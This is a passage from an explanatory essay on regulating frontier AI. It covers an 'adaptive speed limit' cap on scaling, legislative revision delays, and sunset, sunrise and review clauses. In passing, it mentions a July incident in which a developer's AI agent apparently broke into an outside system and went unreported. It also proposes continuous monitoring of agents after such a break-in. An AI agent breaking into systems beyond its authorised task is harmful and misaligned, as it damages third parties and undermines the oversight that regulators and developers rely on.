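One proposed solution is an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far a firm may scale the technology in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own evidence.

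Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other system of taxes and limits gives a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm knows and however much it likes risk. If the firm goes as far as the cap allows, society gets what the regulator would have chosen. If the firm holds back, it must think caution is worthwhile, and since it likes risk more than society does, that caution is worthwhile for society too.

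They also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only policy that both has that guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it later. A regulator therefore doesn't have to commit to it in advance. The results still hold if the technology can also be made safer over time, for example through AI safety research.

The theorems assume a regulator that wants what is best for society, can measure how far the firm has scaled, can enforce the cap perfectly and can revise it as soon as it learns something new. A legislature that had to pass a new law for each revision would be much slower. If the largest training runs quadruple in size every year, they grow by a factor of about 2.5 in the eight months that the EU took to pass its Omnibus. A cap that proved too loose could permit a lot of dangerous growth in that time.

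An agency could change the cap faster, but only if the legislature let it do so on its own. This is awkward for opponents of early regulation, because they expect officials to misuse the very discretion that would protect against lock-in. Supporters also have reason to worry about who would run the agency.

The model has only one firm, so the guarantee doesn't cover rivals abroad who ignore the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the cap should be, who should decide and how to enforce it. In June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, they wrote that more powerful AI had not caused significant harm and that policy action might still be premature.

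### Tools for revising a rule

Under a sunset clause, a law expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This shifts the burden of proof from the law's opponents to its supporters. But a good law can also expire because of deadlock or lobbying. The ten-year US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons ended in 2004 when Congress did not renew it.

Whether a sunset clause helps depends on how well the legislature can tell good rules from bad ones. The clause has no benefit if the legislature renews every rule without reviewing it. Suppose a rule has a 70 percent chance of lowering risk and a 30 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. If the legislature would wrongly let a good rule expire 20 percent of the time, the clause has a 14 percent chance of removing a good rule. It then reduces risk on average only if the legislature would let a bad rule expire more than about 47 percent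 of the time, since 47 percent of 30 is also about 14.

Scheduled reviews don't risk losing a good law by accident, but officials can easily ignore them. Dickinson and Frazier think the law should specify in advance who will do the review, what they will measure and which findings will lead to a change. Otherwise the review may become a formality. SB 53 names the department responsible for California's review, but no finding obliges the legislature to act. The review also concentrates on whom the law should cover, so the state could complete it every year without learning whether the law improves safety.

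A legislature can also tie a rule to evidence instead of a date. Dickinson and Frazier recommend "sunrise clauses", which delay a law until the government is ready to enforce it, for example because an agency has hired enough experts. This would prevent the EU's problem of duties being about to start without standards. But the law would never take effect if the government were never ready. Companies that help write technical standards would also have a reason to work slowly if their duties began only when the standards were finished. The EU chose fixed dates for the postponed duties, which avoids indefinite delay but could leave companies without standards again in December 2027.

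Evidence can also trigger stricter rules. For example, a law might require continuous monitoring of a developer's agents after one of them breaks into an outside system. This works only if officials learn of the break-in, and California's rules did not require OpenAI to report the July attack.

Starting with disclosure comes closest to Collingridge's advice, since a mistake in a disclosure rule does little harm and the state can repeal the rule quickly. But disclosure alone doesn't stop a company from doing something dangerous while the evidence builds up, and the legislature may take years to respond. A state could shorten that delay by passing the stricter duty in advance, to take effect once an incident is reported.
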